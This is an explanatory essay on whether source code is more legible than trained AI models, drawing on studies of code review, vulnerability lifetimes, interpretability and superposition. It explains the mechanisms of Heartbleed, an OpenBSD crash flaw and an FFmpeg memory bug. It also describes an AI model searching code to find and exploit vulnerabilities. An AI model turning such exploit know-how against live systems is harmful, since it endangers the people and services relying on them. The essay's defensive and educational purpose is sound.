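# Is source code really easier to inspect than a trained AI model?

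## The claim that code can be read and trained models cannot

Software engineers look for errors in a program partly by reading it. The program is text that determines what the computer will do, and a person who knows the programming language can follow it line by line. A trained AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no such text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that an automatic process sets. Many people who work on AI conclude that reading uncovers the errors in ordinary software but none in a model. Sceptics reply that this overstates how well reading works for software.

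### From source code to a running program

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. It consists of instructions in a language such as C or Python, with names the programmers choose and comments the computer ignores. Suppose a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver. The app's codebase, which is all of its source code, includes a few lines that take the customer's entry, check that it is not negative and add it to the bill.

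A processor cannot execute those lines directly. For a language like C, a program called a compiler first translates them into a binary, a file of machine instructions that usually lacks the names and comments. For Python, an interpreter carries out the code while the program runs. In both cases, the instructions follow from what the programmer wrote. If the programmer forgot to check for negative amounts, a customer can enter a tip of minus ten pounds and pay less for dinner, and the cause is in the lines where the check should be. An error that an attacker can use in this way is a vulnerability.

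### From data to weights

Training produces a model. In *microgpt*, a guide from February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fit the whole procedure into 200 lines of Python. The program reads a file of 32,033 first names and produces a model that makes up new ones.

The model is a neural network, a large calculation made up mostly of small, similar units called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from many inputs. In Karpathy's network, a typical neuron multiplies each of its 16 inputs by a separate number, called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network has 4,192 weights in all, including those in other parts of the calculation, and they are random before training.

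Training then repeats the following steps 1,000 times:

1. The program takes one name from the file, say "emma".
2. At each position in the name, the network assigns a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for the end of the name).
3. The program computes the loss, which measures how bad the predictions were. At each position this is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct symbol, and the program averages it over the name. A certain and correct prediction has a loss of 0. An even guess among 27 symbols has a loss of log 27, or about 3.3.
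4. For every weight, the program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much.
5. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Training aims to lower the loss. Over the 1,000 steps, the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37, which means the probability given to the correct symbol typically rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11. The finished model produces names such as "karia" and "vialan". It has learned, among other regularities, that names rarely contain three consonants in a row, although none of the program's 200 lines mentions consonants. Karpathy points out that the same program, given a file of city names, will train a model that makes up city names, with no other change to the code.

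Commercial models are trained with the same loop at a much larger scale, with hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on scores for its own answers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts such models with ordinary software in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, who describes them as "grown more than they are built". Amodei writes that a delivery app lets its users tip because a person programmed that in, whereas nobody can say precisely why a model summarising a document picks one word over another.

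### Three things to inspect

A critic who wants to inspect an AI system can examine its code, the information about its training data, or its weights. *The Open Source AI Definition*, the Open Source Initiative's attempt to settle what "open source" should mean for AI, lists these three separately.

The training program is ordinary source code, and often short. Karpathy's larger project, which trains a small ChatGPT-style model and includes a web page for talking to it, has about 8,000 lines, according to programmer Simon Willison's *nanochat* (2025). Engineers can and should check the training program like any other, since a mistake in it can spoil the model. But they can learn very little from it about what the finished model will do.

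The training data is also readable, because most of it is human writing. But there is far too much for anyone to read it all, and the data is no longer present when the model answers a question.

A computer runs a trained model using the model's weights and a fairly short program that does the multiplying and adding. Anyone who has the weights file has the exact value of every weight, but can learn almost nothing by looking at them. The complaint that "nobody can read an AI" is sometimes about the training data and sometimes about the weights, and evidence about one often does not apply to the other.

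### Kane's five beliefs

Boyd Kane's October 2025 essay, "Why your boss isn't worried about AI", clearly explains the difference between regular software and AI to a general audience. Kane argues that the public has learned from forty years of warnings that software bugs can do great harm and that engineers can fix them, and that people mistakenly apply the second lesson to AI. Kane lists five beliefs that are true of regular software but not of modern AI.

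1. *Mistakes in the code cause vulnerabilities.* In AI systems, Kane says, the trouble usually comes from the training data, and from the combined effect of large parts of it, so no single bad document is to blame.
2. *Careful analysis of the code will find the bug.* Nobody can work back from a model's bad behaviour to the data that produced it. When a model makes an error of logic, its developers can only guess at the cause and add more data next time.
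3. *Once engineers fix a bug, it will not come back.* Kane adds in a footnote that this assumes they write tests to catch its return. After retraining a model, developers know only that the behaviour no longer appears for the prompts they tried.
4. *Every run of the code does the same thing.* Kane grants that this is technically true of models as well. In practice an extra question mark or a missing capital letter can change the answer, and most companies add some variation on purpose.
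5. *A specification written beforehand yields software that meets it.* Developers can train a model towards narrow, testable goals, such as speaking English. They cannot guarantee that it will never tell a user to commit a crime, and users sometimes discover abilities months after release that the makers did not know about.

Kane acknowledges that these are sweeping statements, and uses "AI" to mean the leading language models of 2025. In a note, Kane also concedes that the claims about software don't hold for distributed systems, for parallel code, or where software and human procedures interact in complicated ways. A distributed system spreads its work over several machines. Parallel code does several things at once, so small differences in timing can change the order of events and the result. These exceptions cover a lot of software, including the systems that run banks, search engines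 and phone networks. Kane's description of regular software fits a program that runs by itself on one machine much better than it fits the systems whose failures make the news.

The contrast over repeatable runs is the weakest of the five. A model outputs probabilities, and the program around it draws the next token at random according to them. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the draw repeatable, but some variation remains. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab, whose post Kane also cites. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load, which slightly alters the arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running models that removes this variation, so that identical prompts get identical answers, but slows them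 by about 34 per cent on average. Fixing the random numbers does not stop a stray question mark in the prompt from changing the answer.

### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can accept everything Kane says about AI and still reject the claims about software. Readable code may go unread. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, sat for two years in a public encryption library that much of the web relied on. The processor executes a binary, which is hardly more informative to the naked eye than a file of weights. Engineers trust old programs largely because faults have been found and fixed over years of use, as several programmers argued in a Hacker News discussion of Kane's essay (beyarkay, *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI*). One of them had seen plenty of attempted fixes leave the code with more bugs than before. AI now writes much of the new code, and Florian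 Herrengt, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a team where the person who worked on a feature does not know where its data comes from and has to ask the AI. A model's developers can run it on 100,000 fresh examples of the kind it will be used on and state its error rate with a margin, whereas a program that passes 100,000 tests may still fail on one odd input that nobody thought of. On this view, the usual comparison is between a small program that somebody could read and a huge model that nobody could, and most of the difference comes from size.

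### Reading time in one unit

Kane's example of training data is FineWeb, a public collection of web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of the web. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 11.25 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute around the clock would need about 85,000 years to read it all, or 375,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. The collection has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb* page, which would raise the total to about 460,000 working years.

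For code, a fair counterpart is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. In the summer of 2026, a figure of 43 million lines for the kernel circulated, for instance in Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). The blogger sk checked it with four counting tools in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* and found that it includes every line of every file. The source files alone contain about 42.6 million lines, of which 32.4 million are code and the rest are comments and blanks.

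The reading speed comes from research on code review. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, written by developers trained to review their own work. It found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or less was effective.

| What one person reads | Size | Pace | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that trains a small chat model | 8,000 lines | 200 lines an hour | 40 hours |
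| Linux kernel | 42.6 million lines | 200 lines an hour | about 106 working years |
| FineWeb, as Kane counts it | 11.25 trillion words | 250 words a minute | 375,000 working years |

These figures give some support to each side. One person cannot do a century of work, and the kernel would grow while they read. sk measured a net gain of 563,000 lines in a single release cycle, which would take another 1.4 working years to read. The reader would also miss many defects, since even "effective" review in Kemerer and Paulk's study found just over half of those in the code. Kane supposes that a piece of regular software has "hundreds of thousands of lines", which is about a hundredth of the kernel's size. Still, a hundred people could read the kernel in a year, and large companies employ many more programmers than that, whereas no employer could hire enough people to read FineWeb.

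The table understates the gap between the two reading times because its kernel figure is based on slower, more careful reading than its FineWeb figure. The kernel's lines average about 37 characters, or roughly six words, so a code reviewer covers about 1,250 words an hour, while Kane's reader covers 15,000. At the reviewer's pace, reading FineWeb would take about 4.5 million working years.

The problem with the comparison is that training data is not what runs. A line of the kernel becomes particular machine instructions, and deleting it may stop the system from working, whereas deleting one web page from FineWeb would very likely change nothing noticeable. The Open Source Initiative warns in its explanation of *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that training data "does not equate to a software source code", since it is not necessarily what practitioners work on when they modify a trained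 model. The 375,000 years is therefore the time it would take to read something that affects the model's behaviour only indirectly.

Inspection also depends on knowing which parts matter, which size alone does not show. The largest driver in the kernel, for AMD graphics hardware, has about 6.35 million lines, which would take 16 working years to read. An engineer chasing a fault on a machine without that hardware can skip all of it, because the folder names show what it is for. FineWeb has no similar labels for finding the pages that make a model bad at logic. With weights, the main obstacle is working out what each one does, not how many there are. Looking at each of the 4,192 weights in Karpathy's model for one second would take 70 minutes, but the reader would still not know which of them keep three consonants from coming in a row.

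### What "legible" has to cover

Reading time thus measures only a small part of legibility, which is how much a person or tool can learn from an artefact itself about what it will do and why. Kane's five beliefs combine several separate questions, and code could be more legible than a model on some of them and equally or less legible on others.

- Can anyone read the artefact? For code this depends on whether reading finds the flaws that matter. For a model it depends on what researchers' tools can extract from weights that mean nothing to the eye.
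- Is there a standard of error? A negative tip is plainly a mistake. A model's answer to a question about medicine or politics may be one that nobody has laid down a rule for, and then even a perfect account of how the model arrived at it would not settle whether it was wrong.
- What does testing show? This is where the sceptic expects models to come out ahead.
- Can engineers trace a known failure to its cause and repair it? Kane's claims about finding bugs and about fixing them for good both belong here, and they could come apart, since a developer may suppress a behaviour without ever learning where it came from.
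- Can anybody prove anything? Reading and testing both leave room for the input that nobody considered. A mathematical proof that a system meets its specification leaves none, provided that someone can write the specification down.

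## How flaws survive in code that anyone can read

The sceptic's best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw that remained for two years in OpenSSL, a public encryption library. In 2014, many websites used OpenSSL to run TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser's address bar.

### What went wrong in OpenSSL

Setting up an encrypted connection takes some work, so it pays to keep one open. A heartbeat is a short message that checks whether the computer at the other end is still there. One computer sends some text, and the other must send exactly the same text back. The message has four parts:

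- one byte that marks it as a heartbeat request
- two bytes that state the length of the text
- the text itself
- at least 16 bytes of padding, which the receiver ignores

If the text is "bird", the stated length is 4 and the whole message takes up 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 bytes. When such a message arrived, the faulty version of OpenSSL did the following:

1. It read the stated length from the message.
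2. It set aside enough memory for a reply of that length.
3. It copied that many bytes into the reply, starting at the first letter of the text.
4. It sent the reply.

The code never compared the stated length with the size of the message that had arrived. An attacker could therefore send "bird" and state a length of 65,535, the largest number that two bytes can hold. The server would copy the four letters and the next 65,531 bytes of its memory, then send everything back. A busy server's memory holds whatever it has recently handled, which could include passphrases and encryption keys, as Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* explains.

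The repair added a missing comparison. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, a catalogue entry from the US standards institute, gives the condition as 1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ length of the record, where "payload" is the stated length of the text. The attacker's message fails this check, because 65,554 is more than 23, so the repaired code discards it. The heartbeat standard already required implementers to do this. The check had to be added in two places, because OpenSSL had a copy of the faulty routine for each of two variants of the protocol. In OpenSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, the text of the fix, the main passage in the first file grows from 26 lines to 36.

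According to Kuruvilla, the heartbeat feature arrived with OpenSSL 1.0.1 in March 2012, and Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported the flaw on 1 April 2014. Researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently, and OpenSSL announced it on 7 April. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) points out that the faulty versions had spread widely by then, partly because security professionals had been urging everyone to move to newer versions of TLS.

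### Why reviewers and tools missed it

OpenSSL's developers had tried to keep flaws like Heartbleed out of their code. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, writes that more than one person reviewed the code and that the developers used various tools. Wheeler asks why nobody found the flaw earlier and what would have caught it.

Those tools included static analysers, which search source code for errors without running it. To catch Heartbleed, an analyser has to follow data through the program. *Heartbleed and static analysis* (Lippert, 2014) explains the usual terms. A "source" is where outside data enters, such as an incoming message. A "sink" is an operation that can do harm if outside data controls it, such as copying a stated number of bytes. The analyser should raise an alarm when data can get from a source to a sink unchecked.

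Heartbleed fits this pattern exactly, and the leading analysers still missed it. The computer scientist John Regehr took a class through some of the 151 defects that one of them, Coverity, had reported in OpenSSL. In *Heartbleed and Static Analysis*, he notes with some puzzlement that Heartbleed was not on the list. Lippert, who worked at Coverity, confirmed that the tool did not yet detect such defects, and the company shipped a new check within days.

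GrammaTech, a rival toolmaker, examined why its own analyser had missed Heartbleed. *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar* reports that the paths through the code to the faulty statements were long, and that the data passed through many levels of indirection, in which the program stores the address of something instead of the thing itself. The code also used many function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of the code to run next. Where one is used, the text does not show which code will run. An analyser that had to establish where the length came from needed to work through all of this, but a person could have spotted the missing comparison by reading the heartbeat routine alone.

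So people had the easier task and still did not do it. Perhaps nobody read those lines with the right question in mind, or perhaps people read them attentively and the flaw was hard to see. These explanations have different consequences for the comparison with trained models. We cannot tell from a single case which is correct, but studies of many flaws and experiments on reviewers can help.

### How long flaws usually last

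*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates the lifetimes of vulnerabilities in 11 large open-source projects written in C or C++. A lifetime runs from the change that introduced the flaw to the change that fixed it. The end date is easy to find because developers usually record which change fixed which flaw, but the start date has to be estimated. For each of 5,914 vulnerabilities with known fixes, the researchers took the lines that the fix removed and the lines next to those it added, then used the project's history to find the change that last modified each line. They estimated the start date by averaging the dates of these changes, giving more weight to changes that turned up more often.

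Estimates of this kind can be off by years for a single flaw, but they are much more reliable for average lifetimes. The researchers checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose true origins people had traced by hand. The errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, but they mostly cancelled out, so the average was only 117 days too high.

| Project | Average lifetime | In years |
|---|---|---|
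| Chromium (the basis of Google's browser) | 758 days | 2.1 |
| Firefox | 1,339 days | 3.7 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 days | 4.7 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 days | 7.1 |
| Tcpdump (a network monitoring tool) | 3,169 days | 8.7 |
| All vulnerabilities in the 11 projects | 1,501 days | 4.1 |

By OpenSSL's standards, then, Heartbleed came to light early. It lasted about two years where the average is seven.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, with density f(x) = (1/1501) · e^(−x/1501), where x is the age in days. Half of the flaws are fixed within ln 2 × 1501, or about 1,041 days. Under this distribution, a flaw has about a 22 per cent chance of being fixed in the coming year, whether it is one week old or ten years old. This looks more like a search that lands on places more or less at random than like readers working steadily through the code, because steady reading would leave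 the harder flaws, which would take longer and longer to find. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sample excludes flaws that are still undiscovered, and these would lengthen the averages by an unknown amount.

Some of the findings suggest that reading and testing code worked in practice. Vulnerable lines were younger on average than the rest of the code, so people looking for flaws were removing them faster than ordinary editing would. But the average age of the flaws fixed each year rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt the optimistic explanation that developers were clearing an old backlog and adding few new flaws, because that would have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed exponential.

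A larger and more recent set of flaws comes from the Linux kernel, whose developers began issuing official vulnerability numbers themselves in February 2024. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,464 of these flaws. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its fix was 1,976 days, or 5.4 years. Over 89 per cent of the fixes came more than a year after the flaw was introduced, and only 0.14 per cent came within a week.

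The kernel's developers maintain several versions at once, and the study counts a flaw separately for each version in which it appeared. It measures the time until the fix reaches that version, which includes delays in copying a known fix into old versions. The median was 3.0 years in the newest of the six lines of releases and 7.3 in the oldest, and the newest is the better guide to how long flaws go unnoticed. The kernel team also gives a number to almost any fix for a weakness, however slight, so many of the 6,464 would never interest an attacker.

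Flaws are hard to find by reading partly because many arrive in large changes. The median change that introduced a flaw added 56 lines, and a quarter of them added 239 or more, while the median fix added four lines and removed two. Two of the researchers examined 23 of the large changes by hand. Most added a new feature, such as a driver, or reorganised existing code, and few were badly written. One added a file system, with over 24,000 lines in 55 files. A careful reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need three working weeks to check that change for a flaw that another developer later corrected in half a dozen lines.

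### What happens when people do read

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers would notice known flaws in code. They planted two in a change to a program and asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review it online. The program wrote private information into an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups and gave each group different instructions.

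| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the leaky error message | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for them, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for them, with a checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The 68 per cent in the last row is calculated from the counts; the paper's own table gives 61. A single sentence of instruction made a large difference, and the checklists had no additional effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Several reviewers who had not received the instruction said they had been focusing on other things, such as the code's structure and readability. This seems to be normal. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 about how they review code, most did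 not mention security as something they focus on.

This is good evidence that reviewers miss flaws they are able to see. But even among people looking for security flaws, about half missed each one, in a change short enough to review in one sitting. In an earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages holidays. In one version, employees could buy a negative number of days off and receive money for them, which is the same mistake as the negative tip in the delivery app. In the other, an attacker could put database commands in an employee's identity number. After a first review, the researchers told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 never did.

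Hiring reviewers does not help much either. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, includes a study of 30 paid reviewers who searched a small web application for flaws by hand. Their overall success was low and varied greatly from person to person. None found all seven known flaws, and neither education nor experience predicted who would do well.

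Records of real reviews look a little better. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. But they raised memory errors, the category that includes Heartbleed, less often than the projects' past vulnerabilities would suggest.

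The results agree fairly well with Kemerer and Paulk's, where unhurried review found just over half of the defects. A person who looks at a short piece of code with the right question in mind has something like an even chance of seeing what is wrong with it, but most lines in a large codebase have no such reader. Several independent readers would do better than one, though not by as much as multiplying their individual chances of missing a flaw would suggest, because a flaw that one person finds hard to see is often hard for the next.

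### Paths and invariants

Some philosophers of science think a more basic problem than lack of attention is the number of paths a program can take. A branch is a point where a program goes one way or another, depending on some condition. If a program has *n* branches in sequence, and their outcomes are independent, there are 2^*n* paths through it. Ten branches give 1,024 paths. A program of a few thousand lines can easily contain 300 branches, which give about 2 × 10^90 paths. A machine that had checked a billion billion paths every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35.

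Scientists increasingly rely on programs to produce their results. Traditional methods for estimating error assume that checking part of a whole can show how errors are distributed throughout it. In *Software Intensive Science* (2014), John Symons and Jack Horner argue that this assumption fails for software, because programs have so many branches that almost all paths go unchecked, and the checked ones need not resemble the rest. If they are right, the fact that people can read every line of a program is little evidence that anyone can know what it will do.

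Programmers avoid checking every path separately by dividing a program into modules, which are parts that affect one another only through agreed inputs and outputs. They also look for invariants, which are statements that hold at some point in the program no matter which path led there. The heartbeat routine needed the invariant "The reply contains no more text than the request did." One comparison just before the copying would have guaranteed it for every path through OpenSSL that reaches that line. Modules also reduce the number of paths to check. If the 300 branches sit in 60 functions with five branches each, and a reader can understand each function separately, there are 60 × 32 = 1,920 paths to consider, which would take a few weeks.

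The program therefore has too many paths to check them all, but people may still be able to understand it. That depends on how well its modules are separated. GrammaTech's account of OpenSSL describes poorly separated code, in which function pointers and indirection connect distant parts. Parallel code is even harder to understand, because another part of the program may change a value after it is checked but before it is used. Symons and Horner's argument is stronger for more tangled programs. How tangled a program is depends on how people built it, and this varies a good deal between codebases.

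### An old worry about large programs

Computer scientists worried about this long before neural networks were useful. In a 1967 essay, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described what happens when a program grows through patches that its programmer only partly understands. The programmer loses track of the details, can no longer predict the result, and starts to rely on hope. Minsky was partly answering people who believed that a computer could do only what its programmer had in mind.

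Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA and later became a critic of the field, took Minsky's description as a warning. In "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he quotes Minsky and applies the description to the large systems that governments and companies were beginning to depend on. Teams built these systems over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time a system was in full use. Nobody who remained understood the whole system or could say on what grounds it reached its results. Weizenbaum made an exception for programs based on a strong theory of their subject, such as one that worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, because a reader can use the theory to understand what each part should do.

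The kernel study offers some modern support. Maintainers often merge many small changes into one before accepting them, which keeps the history tidy but removes the record of how the code came about. Many kernel flaws trace back to a single entry from 16 April 2005, when Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, moved the code to a new system for tracking changes and left the earlier history behind. A developer who wants to know why an older line is there has to look elsewhere or guess.

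Weizenbaum feared that nobody could understand a system as a whole, but a reader could spot Heartbleed without that understanding. The mistake was visible in one routine to anyone who knew that a stranger controls the length field. Even when a program is incomprehensible as a whole, most of its flaws may be visible in a few lines. If so, a patient reader who checked every few lines with the right question in mind should find many of them.

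### AI reviewers

One such reader is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About 50 organisations received access, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search open-source code.

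The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and give the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain one. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then examine different files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might go wrong, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats this as needed. If it finds a flaw, it writes a report with an input that triggers it, and another copy judges whether the flaw is real and worth attention.

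The oldest flaw that the model had found by then was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and it allowed an attacker to crash any machine that answered network connections. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. The flaw arises as follows:

1. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch lay within the data it had sent. It did not check the start. By itself this was harmless.
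2. If one report removed the only gap in the list and also added a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the system crashed.
3. For that to happen, the start of the stretch had to be at or before the start of the gap, and also after the last byte that the receiver had acknowledged. No ordinary number can be both.
4. The positions are 32-bit numbers, which start again from zero after about four billion. OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which gives the right answer only if they are less than 2^31 apart.
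5. Because of the missing check in step 1, an attacker could choose a start about 2^31 away from the real data. Both comparisons then came out true, and the machine crashed.

Another find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for many large services. To decode one common format, FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice of the picture each small block belongs to. It first fills the table with the number 65,535, to mean "no slice yet". Real videos have a handful of slices per picture, but an attacker can make a picture with 65,536. FFmpeg then treats blocks that do not exist as part of slice number 65,535, and writes outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 made it exploitable. Since then, human reviewers had missed it, as had automatic tools that fed the library millions of random files. Carlini and colleagues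 think it would be difficult to build a working attack on it, so a flaw's age does not show how dangerous it is.

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Across all projects, the researchers counted thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical. Professional reviewers checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them.

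When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. This was largely because people had to check each report before passing it on, and the model could produce reports faster than they could check them.

The delay also limited what outsiders could check, because publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. For some of these flaws, the researchers published only a fingerprint, a short code computed from the report that readers can later use to check whether anyone has altered the report. They promised to publish the reports within 135 days of telling the maintainers about the flaws.

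### Illegible or unread?

These finds support the sceptic's factual claim. Readable code did contain thousands of serious flaws, some for decades, in projects that experts had examined repeatedly. But the finds also undermine the sceptic's conclusion. The OpenBSD code had not changed just before the model read it, and discovering the flaw required only that code and general knowledge of how computers handle numbers. Legibility includes what a tool can learn from an artefact, so the code was already legible before the flaw was found.

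All three flaws also fit the programmers' reply about invariants. OpenSSL needed the stated length to fit the message, OpenBSD needed the start of a stretch to lie within the data sent, and FFmpeg needed its slice numbers to stay below 65,535. Each of these invariants can be stated in a short sentence about a few variables, and finding the flaw meant noticing that nothing in the code enforced it, which didn't require counting paths.

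However, the model also ran the programs to test its guesses, and for memory errors it had a tool that reliably shows whether a crash is real. The published results do not separate reading from running, so the model's success is evidence for the two together. Hindsight can also make a flaw look easier to find than it was. In 2015 somebody found Heartbleed again with a tool that feeds programs random input, and the tool's author, mz (2015), asked whether anyone would have thought to run it in that way, on that code, before they knew about the bug. Hindsight did not affect the Anthropic finds, since the flaws were new to everyone, but the researchers report the successes and cannot say how many flaws the model missed.

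People also miss flaws in code they have read. Sixty developers could not find a flaw in 140 lines even after being told it was there. A codebase may be readable to a machine but, in practice, only partly readable to the people who maintain it. Kane's second belief, that careful analysis of the code will find the bug, was therefore never true of human readers in general. It is closer to true of AI reviewers, although a review that finds no flaws doesn't show that the code has none.

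Searching source code for flaws is laborious and unreliable, but checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is much easier. Heartbleed took two years to find, yet a programmer who sees the routine and is told that the sender chooses the length can confirm the mistake in minutes. The OpenBSD flaw takes longer to follow, but each of its five steps corresponds to something in the source, so a skeptic can check them one at a time without trusting the model that found it.

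Later data should show how much of the backlog was merely unread. Alexopoulos and colleagues reasoned that a really effective new method of finding flaws would first raise the average age of fixed flaws, as it turned up old ones, and then lower it sharply, as it began to catch new ones soon after they appeared. They did not find this pattern in Linux after random-input tools came into wide use around 2016. Old flaws in the code for USB devices, for instance, kept coming to light for years, each time someone improved the tools. If AI reviewers follow the same course, every stronger model will find decades-old flaws that the previous one missed, and this will support the sceptic's case that some of this code was hard to read and not just neglected. The many old flaws found at once in 2026 match the predicted rise in average age. The drop would have to show up in the lifetimes of flaws that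 programmers are introducing now.

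## What researchers can read in a trained network

A programmer checking OpenSSL for Heartbleed needs to read one routine. A weights file has no routines, names or comments, so reading it requires tools. Interpretability research builds these tools and tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who compared the job to turning a binary back into readable source code. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because a binary comes from a program that somebody wrote, whereas nothing guarantees that a trained network contains an explanation short enough for a person to follow.

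The neuron is the obvious unit to start with, but for years most researchers believed that neurons do not each stand for one feature, meaning one property of the input such as "this text is French". If each neuron did, researchers could label the neurons and trace how they combine, as an engineer follows variables through a program.

### One neuron, several jobs

The most famous evidence came from neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The neuron responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The closest thing in software would be a variable that holds a tip in one part of the program and a postcode in another.

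One piece of knowledge can also depend on many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) usually had to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. Learned behaviour is distributed across many neurons, each of which serves many features.

That description covers two different situations, which an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, calls composition and superposition. In composition, each neuron has a plain meaning, and a reader can work out what a combination of them represents. For example, if a network has one neuron each for red, blue, squares and circles, a red square activates the red and square neurons, and there is no separate neuron for "red square". In superposition, the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions,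 so no single neuron has a plain meaning.

### Three features in two neurons

The smallest example has two neurons and three features: the text is French, the text mentions a dog, the text is a recipe. Each feature is either active (1) or not (0). The values of the two neurons, which may be negative here, are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The network gives each feature a direction on that plane, and the three directions lie 120 degrees apart:

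- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- recipe: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store a text, the network adds the directions of the features active in it. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the two results. This calculation gives 1 for a direction and itself, and −0.5 for any two different directions. For French and dog, the sum is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5. The network then replaces negative readings with zero, as the neurons in Karpathy's small model do.

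| Active features | Stored point | Readings (French, dog, recipe) | After cutting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, while two active features are each recovered at half strength. If three are active, as in a French recipe that mentions a dog, none of them is recovered.

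Whether superposition helps depends on how often the features are active together. If each is active with probability *p*, independently of the others, the network makes an error whenever two or more are active, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If the network instead gave two features a neuron each and ignored the third, it would make an error whenever the third was active, which has probability *p*. Superposition makes fewer errors for every *p* below one half. At *p* = 0.01, it fails on about 3 texts in 10,000, compared with 100 in 10,000 for the alternative.

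Language models need many features that are much rarer than that, such as one for a particular village or chess opening. They also have thousands of dimensions. A space that large can hold far more directions than it has dimensions while keeping nearly all pairs of them close to perpendicular, which makes the overlaps much smaller than 0.5. So there are good theoretical reasons to expect superposition in a network that has more features to represent than dimensions.

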